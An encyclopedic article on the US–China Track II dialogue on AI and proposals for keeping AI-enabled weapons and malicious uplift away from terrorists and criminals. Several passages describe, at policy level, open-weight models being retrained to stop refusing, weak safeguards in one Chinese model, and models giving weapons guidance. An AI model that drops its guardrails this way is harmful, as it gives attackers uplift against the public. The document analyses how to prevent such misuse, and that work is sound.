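# The Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue and its proposals for keeping AI weapons from non-state actors

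## The dialogue and its early statements on AI weapons, 2019–2025

The US–China Track II Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence and National Security is a series of unofficial meetings between American and Chinese experts. The Brookings Institution, a research institute in Washington, and the Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) at Tsinghua University in Beijing have run it since October 2019. The dialogue has mainly addressed how the two countries' armed forces might use AI and how they could avoid an accidental war. It has also come to address whether the two countries share an interest in keeping AI-enabled weapons and dangerous AI capabilities from non-state actors. These are people and groups outside any government, here chiefly terrorists, criminal organisations and hackers.

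In 2020, participants devoted a few sentences to keeping AI weapons from non-state actors. By early 2026 it was a main topic at one of their meetings, and later that year it was part of the preparations for talks between the US and Chinese governments. The experts meet in private, so the public record consists of what they have written and said elsewhere. Their statements bind neither government, and no author speaks for the other delegates.

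### Track II dialogue

Diplomats call formal talks between governments Track I. Track II talks bring together experts who hold no government post, many of them former officials, to discuss subjects that their governments find hard to raise with each other. Ryan Hass, who directs Brookings' China centre and has helped lead the American team, said in the Brookings podcast episode *From Geneva* (2026) that he had met scepticism about such meetings both in government and since leaving it. His guest R. David Edelman, an MIT researcher and former official who also takes part in the dialogue, replied that the meetings are valuable because they offer deniability. Experts can try out ideas, and governments can then take up some of them or walk away. Serving officials, he added, have little time for "100-hour dialogues, 50-page studies". He said a Track II group may supply better ideas than official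 negotiators, but did not claim that it has better access.

The influence of such talks is hard to establish because most of the testimony comes from participants. In *Experts link up in Thailand for US-China Track 2 dialogue on AI*, an anonymous American in what appears to be a separate US–China series told DefenseScoop that AI would probably not have reached the agenda of the two presidents' November 2023 summit without Track II preparation. A former senior US official in the same series assumed that someone at every meeting had the job of collecting information on the Americans, but did not mind because the Americans wanted their message to reach the Chinese government.

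### Organisers, leaders and rounds

Chris Meserole, who helped start the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue, described its origins at a public event in January 2025, transcribed in Brookings' *How will artificial intelligence impact security relations* (2025). In about 2018, he said, people in both capitals were talking of an AI arms race. AlphaGo, a program that had beaten the best human players of the board game Go, had persuaded many that the technology was moving fast. Meserole and his colleagues feared that each country would build up its forces without understanding what the other was doing, and that the two might end up in a conflict neither wanted. They also drew on the history of nuclear weapons, where rules had emerged between two rivals first and spread to other countries later. Xiao Qian, CISS's deputy director, recalled that Brookings approached the Chinese side after a session on AI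 at a Tsinghua forum in July 2019. Both founders' accounts are about relations between states and do not mention terrorists.

The dialogue's funding came from the Berggruen Institute, an American research institute, and the Minderoo Foundation, the charity of the Australian businessman Andrew Forrest, according to Brookings' *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue*, an April 2024 article by Hass and Colin Kahl. By January 2025 Kahl was crediting Minderoo alone with making the dialogue possible.

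Fu Ying, a former Chinese vice minister of foreign affairs and the chair of CISS, led the Chinese side in the early rounds. Her counterpart was John Allen, a retired US Marine Corps general who had commanded NATO's force in Afghanistan and was then president of Brookings. Allen still held that role at the sixth round in April 2022 (CISS, 2022). Kahl, who had been under secretary of defense for policy in the Biden administration, spoke at the eighth round, in Milan in September 2023. By January 2025 he had headed the American delegation for about two years. Xiao became more prominent on the Chinese side, and she is listed first among the team in CISS's *Interim Report* (2024). The list also includes two retired senior colonels and ends with a note that a few important members prefer to remain unnamed.

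The teams met in Beijing in October 2019, in Munich in February 2020 and online in late October 2020. The pandemic kept the next few rounds online. The teams were meeting in person again by the Milan round, and they held the ninth round in Munich in February 2024. They met in Bali and Venice later that year. Xiao, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.*, counted 14 rounds by June 2026.

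### Two meanings of "AI weapons"

"AI weapons" can mean two things. One is a weapon that uses AI, such as a drone whose software finds, tracks or strikes targets. The most extreme case is the autonomous weapon, which Brookings' *Glossary of artificial intelligence terms* (2024) defines as one that, after someone has switched it on, can "select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". The American team wrote this glossary as one of the parallel glossaries that the two sides compiled to compare their vocabularies.

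The phrase can also mean an AI model that is not itself a weapon but helps someone build one or mount an attack. It may be a general-purpose model of the kind behind a chatbot, which a user asks for help with breaking into a power company's network or growing a dangerous microbe. Malicious uplift is the extra ability to do harm that such a model gives someone. In *Can the US and China cooperate on AI?*, a 2026 interview, Hass and the Brookings fellow Kyle Chan discussed threats from non-state actors in this sense. Chan proposed three joint measures against malicious uplift, and spoke of cyberattacks, attacks on infrastructure and biological weapons.

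The distinction affects what a government could do, because a group that wants an armed drone has to obtain hardware, while one that wants a model's help may need only an account or a download. Much of the prevention therefore falls to the companies that build and release models. The distinction also helps to date the dialogue's statements, because most of the AI that worried the experts when they first met in 2019 was still narrow. In January 2024, Graham Webster and Hass observed in Brookings' *A roadmap for a US-China AI dialogue* that individual models had gone from serving a narrow range of tasks to answering a wide and sometimes unknowable range of queries.

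### The essays of December 2020

For the first 15 months the teams agreed to keep their discussions confidential. They ended the silence in December 2020 with a pair of essays in the magazine *Noema*: Fu and Allen (2020), in *Together, The U.S. And China Can Reduce The Risks From AI*, each gave an account of the first three rounds. Allen set out four focus areas:

- Off-limits targets: whether AI-enabled weapons need new limits on what they may attack, or "AI-free zones" where nobody may use them.
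- Proportionality and human oversight: how countries can keep these weapons from escalating a conflict by accident.
- Off-limits data: what data may train a weapon, and whether countries should agree to prevent attacks that corrupt it, for example by fooling a system into taking civilian targets for military ones.
- International norm-building: what part the two countries should play in making rules for military AI.

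He also reported that both teams affirmed three points. The use of AI-enabled weapons should comply with international law, above all with the principles of distinction (attackers must tell military targets from civilian ones) and proportionality (they must not cause civilian harm out of proportion to the military gain). Humans should keep appropriate oversight or control of the weapons. The two sides should also hold further dialogues.

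Non-state actors appear in none of the four areas or three points, but Allen included them in his longer list of shared concerns. After the speed at which AI could escalate a conflict, he listed the spread of AI-enabled weapons and "the potential for non-state actors to exploit such systems". His next item was the risk to civilians, who he said might suffer if "malicious actors" exploited such weapons.

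Fu wrote, more loosely, that AI technology spreads easily and so "may end up in the hands of hackers" who would use it to endanger public security. Because she was writing about AI technology in general, which could include software for attacking computers, her remark comes closer than Allen's to the later worry about uplift. But she used it to support the modest point that public education should reflect the need for military restraint. She did not propose that China and the United States do anything jointly about hackers.

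The two leaders had named a similar danger in the same publication, which is some evidence of a common concern but thin evidence of a common policy. Fu wrote far more about technical faults in armies' weapons than about this danger, and in her example of a contaminated training dataset, another country was responsible. The most specific Chinese proposal she reported was a five-level scale of weapon autonomy, from semi-automated to fully automated. Allen ended with the danger of a runaway arms race. At a Tsinghua forum the day after the essays appeared, Fu said experts thought the weaponisation of AI was inevitable and wanted a suitable way to govern it, according to the South China Morning Post.

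CISS's notices of the meetings show similar proportions. CISS (2020) reported broad agreement at the October 2020 round that the two countries should push for international rules to reduce several risks, including the "illegal proliferation of AI technologies". It gave no details, and the working agenda consisted of Allen's four areas. Huang (2020) had recorded nearly the same agenda in February, in *The Second Session of “China-US AI Security Dialogue” Held in Munich*. CISS described how the teams worked through five imaginary cases of escalation involving autonomous systems in October 2021. Six months later they compared definitions of lethal autonomous weapons, discussed rules for their use and considered how to test AI systems before deployment. CISS (2023) reported that the scenarios at Milan included drone swarms, natural disasters and large language models, still under the heading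 of military applications.

The design of these exercises reinforced the focus on states. Jacquelyn Schneider, a war-games specialist at Stanford's Hoover Institution who wrote many of the American scenarios, said at the January 2025 event that she never told players whether the country in a scenario was China or the United States. An accident would happen that either side could have caused, and the players would look for a way out. Her method let delegates talk about nuclear escalation without accusing each other. It also meant that the typical danger they considered was a mistake between two armies, with no third party trying to cause harm.

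### Statements of 2024

In November 2023 Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed to open official talks on AI, and members of both teams published advice on what those talks should cover. Webster and Hass sorted their advice into three categories: military uses of AI, positive cooperation, and keeping to what was achievable. They also discussed sharing data for purposes such as climate and disease research, and compatible ways of labelling AI-generated content. They did not list misuse by non-state actors as a topic. They warned officials against letting the meetings turn into arguments over US export controls or Chinese surveillance, and suggested an understanding that only humans can make nuclear launch decisions as an early success.

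Sun Chenghao, a CISS fellow on the Chinese team, and Liu Yuan wrote in *Getting Along in the Complex World of AI* (February 2024) that the two countries had to avoid the "uncontrolled proliferation of AI technology". They also suggested cooperation on crime prevention, drug control and counter-terrorism, but by this they meant using AI against criminals and terrorists rather than denying them access to it.

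The April 2024 article by Hass and Kahl for Brookings was the American team's fullest public account since Allen's essay. They repeated the understandings on international law and human oversight, and added that humans must keep control of the final decision to use nuclear weapons. The teams had also agreed that they needed a glossary. Hass and Kahl advised the two governments to examine "areas of mutual vulnerability", meaning AI-enabled systems that could threaten critical infrastructure, for instance by making it easier to hack hospitals, dams, water treatment plants, electrical grids or air traffic control, or threaten public safety by aiding the development and release of dangerous pathogens.

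With these examples, the American team's public statements moved toward the second meaning of "AI weapons", a model that assists an attacker. Hass and Kahl never said who the attacker would be. The pathogen example suggests a terrorist or a rogue scientist, since a germ released in one country can easily spread to the other. The infrastructure example is more ambiguous because US officials had warned, as DefenseScoop noted the following month, that the Chinese government itself was targeting American infrastructure. The phrase "mutual vulnerability" could cover two very different agreements, a promise by the two governments not to attack each other's power grids or a joint effort to stop criminals from doing so.

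The Chinese account, an interim report that CISS released within days, was more explicit than anything Hass and Kahl had written. CISS wrote that experts from both sides saw a need to watch for the misappropriation of AI by "non-state actors such as hackers and terrorists", who would threaten public security. The wording resembles Fu's 2020 sentence but adds terrorists. Like the earlier statements, this one led to no proposal. For the next phase CISS announced, among other work, a group to simulate typical military uses of AI and develop rules and emergency procedures for them.

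Members of another unofficial US–China dialogue, which met in Thailand in May 2024, told DefenseScoop that they planned to discuss generative AI and chemical and biological weapons. One of them mentioned that a terrorist might use AI to create such a weapon.

The first official talks took place in Geneva on 14 May 2024 and ended without a joint statement (China-US Focus, *China and the United States Begin Official AI Dialogue*, 2024). The Americans complained of China's misuse of AI, and the Chinese complained of American "restrictions and pressure" (Keaten and Chan, *In first AI dialogue, U.S. cites ‘misuse’ of AI by China*, 2024). Hass later called the meeting "shambolic" and blamed poor preparation. In Lima that November, Biden and Xi endorsed human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The Track II teams had already agreed on this principle, but that does not show that they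 brought about the endorsement.

Between the two official events, the unofficial teams met in Bali in June and in Venice in October. The June meeting covered terminology, the prospects of AI companies, the government talks and a simulated crisis (CISS, 2024). The October meeting covered disinformation and the catastrophic risks of advanced AI, including in armed conflict (CISS, 2024). Neither CISS summary mentions terrorists or criminals.

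### From January 2025 to the fourteenth round

At the public event on 10 January 2025, both teams had an hour to explain five years of work. No speaker raised misuse by terrorists, criminals or other non-state actors. Kahl talked about the glossary and the Lima statement. Xiao divided the work into identifying safety and security risks, seeking consensus on rules for military AI, and agreeing on terms. The speakers spent most of the remaining time on the arms race, the war games and when AI might match human abilities in general.

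Lu Chuanying, a cybersecurity scholar on the Chinese team, came closest to arguing from shared interests. He said that talks on state behaviour in cyberspace had turned into accusations because nobody could verify who was following the norms. He thought AI safety was a more promising subject because it was more technical and no country wanted AI to escape human control. His argument could also apply to terrorism, but the shared threat he had in mind was malfunctioning machines. *Dialogue turns spotlight on human-centered AI use* (Xu, 2025) reports that Xiao said at the event that scholars should prepare for future risks even if "the government may not be ready to discuss this very directly".

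Fu made a similar argument a month later, around an international AI summit in Paris. In remarks published as *As long as U.S. and China can cooperate and work together* (Fu, 2025), she recalled telling Henry Kissinger and Eric Schmidt in 2019 that people would find a way to control AI if the two countries cooperated, and that the machines were more likely to win if countries turned AI against each other. She listed geopolitical interference as a third safety concern, after the risks of applying and developing AI. She also defended open-source AI, which developers release for anyone to download and run, because she said outsiders can find and repair its weaknesses. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian AI researcher who shared the stage with her, objected that bad actors could misuse it, though he granted that openness makes problems easier to spot. Open release complicates any plan to keep AI capabilities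 from non-state actors, because a developer cannot recall a model that people have already downloaded.

By November 2025, members of both delegations had published a set of essays. In one of them, *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain*, Brookings fellow Melanie Sisson opened with a model of how an AI-powered military crisis unfolds. She traced such crises to either a technical failure or a government's decision to use a system in a provocative or dangerous way. Her model did not include crises started by terrorists.

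Kahl, who headed the American delegation, replied with eight possible steps for the two governments, among them advance notice of military exercises involving AI and a pledge not to use AI against each other's nuclear command systems. All eight concerned relations between states. In a passage on parallel work, he then stated explicitly that the two powers had a common interest in keeping "malign nonstate actors" from using advanced AI models to build cyber, biological or other weapons capable of mass destruction. He proposed no measure to prevent this.

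Kahl argued that military agreements are difficult because inspectors cannot easily tell a drone that uses AI from one that does not, and because the openness needed to check compliance could expose weaknesses or invite spying. Cooperation against third parties might avoid part of that problem, since neither army would have to let the other inspect its weapons, though Kahl did not draw this conclusion himself.

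The Chinese replies paid less attention to non-state actors. Sun proposed sorting risks by who or what triggers them, with "nonstate interventions" as a category beside government decisions and technical flaws, which would have filled the gap in Sisson's model. Xiao (2025) counted terrorism among the threats shaping world politics and cited malicious use as one of the main classes of AI risk. She wrote mainly about the security dilemma, in which each country's efforts to protect itself make the other feel less safe, and she saw rebuilding basic trust as the only way out.

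The meetings also turned to non-state actors in the same months. In Dubai on 15–16 November 2025, participants ran a scenario exercise on the threat to national security from the rise of non-state actors, according to CISS's *The 13th China–U.S. Dialogue* (2025). CISS (2026) lists the misuse of AI by non-state actors as one of three main topics at the Munich meeting in February 2026, along with the terminology of "loss of control" and the ranking of AI risks. The experts there also discussed how AI could affect nuclear and biological security.

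## Kyle Chan's three measures, early 2026

*AI risks from non-state actors*, by the Brookings fellow Kyle Chan, contains the first concrete proposals on the subject. Chan proposed that the two countries agree on common safety guidelines for AI models, share information about attempts to misuse them, and open emergency channels for AI incidents. His essay leads a collection in which one other American delegate and two Chinese delegates reply to him. Brookings dates the collection 29 January 2026, about ten weeks after the Dubai meeting and shortly before the one in Munich.

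Chan wrote that he was building on Kahl's remarks at the most recent round, which was probably Dubai, judging by the dates. In his 2025 essay, Kahl had named the common interest but had not proposed a measure.

### Seven kinds of misuse

Chan began with the low price of advanced AI. For several hundred dollars, he wrote, anyone can use a model that performs at gold-medal level on the International Mathematical Olympiad and programs better than almost any human. Such models let existing attackers work faster and on a larger scale. They also give new abilities to people who previously lacked the knowledge or money to do serious harm. He listed seven kinds of misuse:

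- Cyberattacks, in which many AI agents look for weaknesses in a target's software and exploit them.
- Deepfakes and misinformation, such as invented statements by political leaders.
- Phishing, in which an attacker poses as a colleague or acquaintance to deceive the victim.
- Biological and chemical weapons, where a model could give untrained people expert help.
- Data collection and targeting, which means using public information to choose and study victims.
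- Attack planning, in which a model simulates the defenders' response and helps to improve the plan.
- Autonomous weapons, such as cheap drones that find and strike targets by themselves.

Only the last of these is itself a weapon. None of Chan's three measures deals with drones or the parts for building them, so they do little about the danger Allen raised in 2020.

Chan singled out biological weapons because an engineered pathogen could cause harm on a global scale. They are also hard to regulate, since the AI tools that help researchers find new treatments could help someone make a disease more contagious or more lethal.

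Xiao Qian reviewed the evidence two months later in Lu, Xiao and colleagues' *非国家行为体滥用人工智能及其对国际安全的影响* (2026), a CISS report whose English title is *Misuse of Advanced AI by Non-State Actors*. Citing the *International AI Safety Report* of February 2026, she noted that several companies could not rule out that their 2025 models would significantly help novices develop biological weapons, and had added safeguards. She cautioned that the report mostly described possible routes to harm and gave few cases of actual misuse. The evidence on cyberattacks was stronger, because AI companies had caught malicious users using their tools in real attacks.

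In April 2026 a group of Chinese and Western scientists, including Yoshua Bengio and the Chinese computer scientist Andrew Yao, signed a joint warning in London. They wrote that if current trends continue, non-state actors with limited technical skill could acquire some state-level cyberattack methods within a year, according to Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026).

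### The argument for a shared interest

Chan argued that an AI-assisted attack could damage infrastructure or public safety in either the United States or China. He added that American and Chinese companies develop and run the vast majority of the best models, and that the most powerful computing clusters are in the same two countries. Both governments therefore have a motive to act, and together they have much of the means to do so. In his May 2026 interview with Hass, Chan said that working together would not require broad trust or any compromise on national interests, and that the two countries could go on competing in AI.

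Market figures support his point about concentration. Chinese models' share of the world's AI workloads rose from 1% in late 2024 to 30% a year later, according to War on the Rocks' *China's AI Is Spreading Fast. Here's How to Stop the Security Risks* (2026), and users had downloaded Alibaba's Qwen models more than 700 million times. Rules that covered both countries' companies would therefore reach most of the market, but not the copies people had already downloaded.

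The shared interest also covers only attackers whom neither government supports, not hackers who work for one of the two states. The victim of an attack may not know at first which kind of attacker it faces.

### Common safety guidelines

Chan's essay mentions an AI-assisted attack on a bank and, separately, an attack disguised to look as if it came from another country. Combining the two can show what each measure would do. Suppose a criminal group uses an AI model to break into an American bank and leaves false traces that point to China.

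Under Chan's first measure, the two countries would agree on common guidelines for releasing AI models. These would identify high-risk uses and set shared restrictions on what a model may do, including guardrails (training and filters that make a model refuse or block dangerous requests) for cyber, chemical and biological topics. The purpose is to prevent what Chan calls "safety arbitrage", in which malicious users look for the least restricted model in either country. If only American models refused to help with the bank attack, the criminals could use a Chinese one. Under common guidelines, models from both countries would refuse, and the criminals would have to trick a model or find help elsewhere.

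In July 2026, the British and American government AI testing bodies found evidence of such a gap when they jointly examined Kimi K3, a model from the Beijing company Moonshot (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026). Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting offensive cyber operations. The public versions of the American models have their safeguards switched on, and the testers had to switch them off to measure the models' full ability.

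Kimi K3 was also much less capable. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network, it reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models. It completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, and the network had no active defenders. A criminal would have to choose between a stronger model with working guardrails and a weaker one that would carry out requests to attack.

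The main problem with the guidelines is that they would apply to the companies that provide models, but many models run outside those companies' control. A company that hosts a model on its own servers can filter requests, suspend accounts and improve its safeguards. People who download an open-weight model can retrain it until it stops refusing, without the developer knowing. The bank's attackers could do this on their own computers, where guidelines on hosted services would not affect them.

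A developer can try to reduce the danger before release by leaving harmful material out of the training data. Moonshot did so with Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight successor to K3, as Constantin reported in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026) for The Next Web. On the company's test of exploiting real software flaws, the released version solved 81% of the tasks, compared with 90.5% for a version trained with that material and 33.3% for K3. Leaving the material out therefore removed about a sixth of the improvement over K3. The released version could probably still solve so many tasks because hacking draws on general programming skill, which Moonshot had kept.

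Moonshot said it wanted to avoid releasing weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability", according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* (2026). Under that standard, the permitted level of hacking ability rises whenever the best models improve. The company also argued that open models help defenders, because more organisations can use them to check their own software. On Moonshot's test, an open model from its Chinese rival DeepSeek scored 85.7%, so an attacker could get round Moonshot's precaution by using DeepSeek's model instead.

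In the CISS report, Xiao proposed a partial answer to the open-weight problem. She rejected a simple choice between open and closed models, because closed ones concentrate power in a few companies. She suggested that developers decide which capabilities to release. General reasoning or programming help could be open, while models with proven chemical or biological weapons capabilities would be restricted. Outside experts would test models before release, and access would widen in stages. Since no developer can fully control an open model, she also wanted safeguards at the cloud companies that rent out computing power. In the same report, Sun Chenghao wrote that governments should hold their own open-source developers responsible for models after release.

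These proposals could be difficult to turn into an agreement. In *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) supported joint work on making open models safer but warned against pressing China to restrict them. Almost all Chinese models are open, they wrote, and China would take such pressure as an attempt to hold back its AI industry. The Trump administration's AI plan of July 2025 also encouraged open models. Guidelines that covered only hosted services would therefore miss much of the problem, but extending them to limit open releases would conflict with American policy and Chinese commercial interests.

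### Sharing information about attempted misuse

Under Chan's second measure, the two countries would tell each other about attempts to misuse models despite the guardrails. They would share what the users did, examples of their prompts and the model's answers, their probable aims, and the individuals or groups who might be behind the attempts. Government agencies and industry groups could then prepare for similar threats and notice patterns that cross borders. Chan pointed out that the two countries had already cooperated, to a limited degree, on terrorism, cybercrime and drugs.

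In the bank example, the criminals might first try an American model, be refused and then continue with a Chinese one, so each company would see only part of their activity. If the American company warned the Chinese one in time, the Chinese company could recognise the same pattern of requests and close the account. If the warning came too late, the companies' combined records could still help investigators trace the attack to the criminals. But if the criminals had used a downloaded model on their own machines, no company would have any record to share.

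Sharing also carries risks for the side providing the information. A company that reveals which prompts it caught also reveals something about how it detects misuse, and perhaps what it fails to detect. The prompts may contain personal data about users, including innocent people the company wrongly flagged. Sun noted in the CISS report that major powers are cautious about exchanging counter-terrorism intelligence and AI models because they fear leaks of sensitive data. In the same report, Lu Chuanying warned that non-state actors could use AI to study public information about safeguards and work out how to evade them, which is a reason to keep any exchange confidential. Some hackers may also work for one of the two governments, and a report about them could alert their employer.

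RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) suggested that, to limit these risks, the two countries could discuss how they govern AI models without going deeply into core technical information. RAND also pointed to a Cold War precedent, in which the United States shared technology with the Soviet Union to reduce the risk of accidental or unauthorised nuclear launches. Earlier contact between the United States and the Soviet Union had helped make that possible, while a lack of contact with China had hindered similar cooperation.

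Li Qiang, a scholar of military law at the China University of Political Science and Law, described a more practical step in the CISS report. Chinese industry is drafting standards for describing and sharing information about security threats. The standards are meant for use within China, but a common format could make it easier to agree on which details to send abroad.

### Emergency channels

The third measure is for an attack already under way. Chan proposed formal and informal channels, or AI "hotlines", through which the two governments could clarify who was responsible before a crisis escalated. He also wanted the governments to use these channels regularly in quiet periods.

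After the attack on the bank, American officials would find the false traces and might suspect the Chinese government. A channel would let them ask Beijing before retaliating, and would let Beijing deny involvement and offer to help find the criminals. But Beijing would deny involvement whether or not it was guilty, so its denial would be credible only with evidence, such as account records from a Chinese AI company or the arrest of a suspect. Lu similarly wrote that attackers could exploit the lack of good methods for tracing AI output to stage false-flag operations and destroy the trust that cooperation depends on.

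Past crises suggest that even getting an answer can be hard. The two countries have had a hotline between their capitals since 1998 and a military telephone link since 2008, according to Lawfare. In March 2009, when Chinese vessels surrounded an American surveillance ship in the South China Sea, a former Pentagon adviser recalled that "No one answered. It just rang." The two militaries spoke roughly 24 hours later, Fortune (2023) reported. According to an article in War on the Rocks, President Jiang Zemin refused President Bill Clinton's call for several days after American forces accidentally bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999, and China's foreign ministry took 12 hours to respond after a mid-air collision in 2001. Criminals using automated tools could do a great deal of damage during such delays.

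Supporters of a channel have tried to address this weakness. Logogram's *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents* recommended a dedicated line for urgent notices, for example when non-state actors steal a model's files or a compromised AI system attacks infrastructure. Godek and Elmgren, in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, argued that officials should first build a standing dialogue, with agreed definitions, routine exchanges of information, procedures for reporting incidents and a joint review after each one. They modeled this on the two militaries' regular talks on safety at sea, and argued that such talks last when meetings are regular and the subject is narrow. People who already know each other and use the same terms may answer sooner and believe each other more readily, though neither government would have to accept the other's account.

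Both governments would also need people who could check what they were told. Chan wrote that all three measures required technical and political support inside each country. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* makes the same argument about official talks, where the leaders' approval produces only "a channel rather than a process" unless agencies can evaluate models and authorise action. Chan had already revised his proposals by the time the two governments agreed on an incident channel in September 2026.

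### The restatement of May 2026

Chan presented all three measures again in his interview with Hass, shortly before President Donald Trump met Xi in Beijing on 14–15 May, but he softened the first two.

| Measure | January 2026 | May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Safety guidelines | A common set that "would prevent" safety arbitrage | A common "nonbinding" set that "would help prevent" it |
| Information sharing | Details of attempted misuse, including the possible individuals or groups involved | "Limited" details, including categories of threat actors |
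| Emergency channels | Clarify who is behind an attack and avoid escalation | The same, with the possibility of a coordinated response |

The January essay had not called for binding guidelines and had already mentioned the value of sharing "even limited information". The new wording made these limits explicit. Omitting suspects' names would reduce the risk to users' privacy and the chance of alerting a state-backed hacker, but it would make the information less useful for catching the criminals in the bank example. Nonbinding guidelines would be easier to accept, but companies would be freer to ignore them, and open-weight models would be no easier to control.

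A commentary in Tech Policy Press endorsed the softer version before the summit. That version was still too ambitious for MacCarthy and Schonander, who argued in July that the two governments should not even aim for shared norms. They wanted the governments to exchange methods for testing models and reducing risks, without making either side's precautions depend on the other's. Such an exchange would be easier to start, but malicious users could still turn to whichever country's models had weaker restrictions.

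## Replies from both delegations: conditions and limits

Three delegates replied to Chan: Michael O'Hanlon, a defence specialist at Brookings; Qi Haotian, who teaches international relations at Peking University; and Zheng Lefeng, a doctoral researcher at CISS. None rejected Chan's premise or his measures, but they disagreed about how much the measures could achieve and what else they would require.

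### O'Hanlon on verification

O'Hanlon argued that AI and microbiology will be harder to regulate than nuclear technology because computers and biological laboratories lack "large, distinctive physical footprints". A satellite can photograph a missile silo, but a laboratory that makes a pathogen may look like one that makes a vaccine. He pointed to the Biological Weapons Convention, whose members have never agreed on a system for verifying compliance.

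His argument applies better to the use of AI than to its development, since the largest models need data centres that are hard to hide. Some treaty proposals focus on those data centres. Jay Kimmel, a former American diplomat writing in the newsletter ChinaTalk, described one called Plan A, under which countries would declare their computing power and pause training by 2029. He thought China might see such a deal as a covert attempt to contain it. A pause would also do little to stop terrorists, who need only a finished model.

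O'Hanlon instead suggested checks on people, including screening anyone who wants to use advanced tools for making DNA and "societal verification" of leading scientists. Societal verification usually means relying on colleagues and the public to report violations. DNA screening has support elsewhere. A contributor to ChinaFile's *Are There Any Good Ideas for AI Governance?* saw a "small but genuine possibility" that the two countries might agree on it or on model safeguards. DNA screening would not help against cyberattacks, which require no laboratory supplies.

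O'Hanlon thought Chan's ideas on safety standards and information sharing made sense but might not be enough. He expected such efforts to work only if the major powers acted with shared purpose and did not use advanced technologies against one another. He ended by urging China and Taiwan to find, within most readers' lifetimes, a form of coexistence, confederation or commonwealth that both could accept.

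Political quarrels have interrupted narrower cooperation. Kimmel noted that China suspended climate talks and several military and law enforcement dialogues after Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the US House, visited Taiwan in 2022. But some of Chan's measures may need less shared purpose than O'Hanlon supposed. In *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, Lonergan (2026) distinguished arms control from confidence-building measures, voluntary steps that help rivals communicate and understand each other's actions. The United States and the Soviet Union used such measures during the Cold War. James Andrew Lewis, who has negotiated with China, also doubted that arms control was the right model for now. According to China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026), he said at a Brookings event that the two countries perceive the risks differently and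 lack the data for such negotiations.

Neither an emergency channel nor an exchange of warnings requires inspectors. Common safety guidelines are more demanding, because a company that follows them may lose customers to one that does not. Wagman (2026) argued in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* that restraint is rational only if each side is confident enough that the other is also constrained. Each country could gain some of that confidence about guardrails on public models by testing the other's models, as the British and American testers did with Kimi K3. Such tests would not reveal what a company offers privately or what users do with a modified copy.

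### Qi on combined risks and conditions for cooperation

Qi argued that the most serious danger comes from a combination of factors, and that a model's capability is only one of them. He listed five:

- how much AI adds to the skills an attacker already has
- how far automation increases the speed and scale of the harm
- how hard it is to identify the attacker
- whether AI is combined with another sensitive field, such as biology, chemistry or autonomous weapons
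- how weak the surrounding institutions are, including cross-border policing, cooperation between courts and the accountability of online platforms

Qi wrote that AI tools for biological design are most dangerous where laboratories are poorly supervised, materials cross borders easily and people share practical know-how online. Deepfakes do limited harm by themselves but can destabilise a fragile society as part of a coordinated campaign. If he is right, governments can reduce the danger without restricting AI models, for example by supervising laboratories better.

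More capable models could weaken this argument by replacing some of the other factors. In the March 2026 CISS report by Lu and colleagues, Xiao Qian described a RAND study in which three models from 2024 gave fairly accurate guidance on recovering live poliovirus from synthetic DNA that anyone can buy. Lacking know-how that once took years of training may therefore be less of an obstacle. But an attacker would still have to buy the DNA, so a check by the supplier could stop them.

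Qi set three conditions for cooperation. It should address specific dangers, such as cyber intrusion or biological misuse, without requiring agreement on political values. It should start with small projects that either side can adjust or abandon. His examples were guardrails on chemical and biological outputs that each country adopts in parallel, limited exchanges between regulators and research institutions, and joint scenario exercises in Track II meetings. It should also be compatible with economic development, because badly designed restrictions could hold back legitimate innovation and make it harder for poorer countries to catch up.

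Qi's second condition conflicts with O'Hanlon's view that shared purpose should come first. Qi expected working-level trust to grow out of repeated small projects. The Cold War exchanges on nuclear safety support Qi, since earlier contact had made them easier. The suspensions of 2022 support O'Hanlon, because years of regular meetings did not protect those dialogues from a dispute over Taiwan.

### Zheng on nuclear non-proliferation

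Zheng began with the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons. The treaty mainly restricts states, but he argued that over several decades it had also helped to keep nuclear weapons from terrorists. He gave three reasons. Strict controls made the critical materials and technologies hard to obtain. Export controls, nuclear security conventions and national obligations made each government responsible for the institutions, companies and individuals on its territory. The major powers also agreed that nuclear terrorism was unacceptable.

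Zheng did not think this system could be applied directly to AI. A bomb requires rare material that governments can guard and count, whereas models, computing power and data are spread across the civilian economy and have many legitimate uses. Users can also copy and adapt a model cheaply. Counter-terrorism agencies traditionally watch physical materials, money and hierarchical organisations, so they may find few traces of a small group using AI.

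These differences mostly undermine the first pillar. Governments could still make companies responsible for preventing misuse and declare certain uses unacceptable, and Zheng proposes much the same. The host of *U.S.-China AI Race Escalates*, a podcast from the Council on Foreign Relations, was more hopeful about the first pillar's nuclear model and suggested that the Non-Proliferation Treaty might become a model for AI safety negotiations in two or three years.

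Zheng called cooperation between China and the United States necessary but "far from sufficient", because if only two countries tighten their rules, malicious users can look for a less regulated system in a third. He proposed that the two governments first revive their official talks with a focus on non-state actors and agree on "red lines", uses of AI that both consider unacceptable. They would then promote these in regional and global forums. At the United Nations, they could put non-state actors on the agenda of its scientific panel and its global dialogue on AI, and press for clear duties on every state to prevent misuse. He cited the 2024 understanding on human control of nuclear weapons as a precedent, though he conceded it was largely symbolic.

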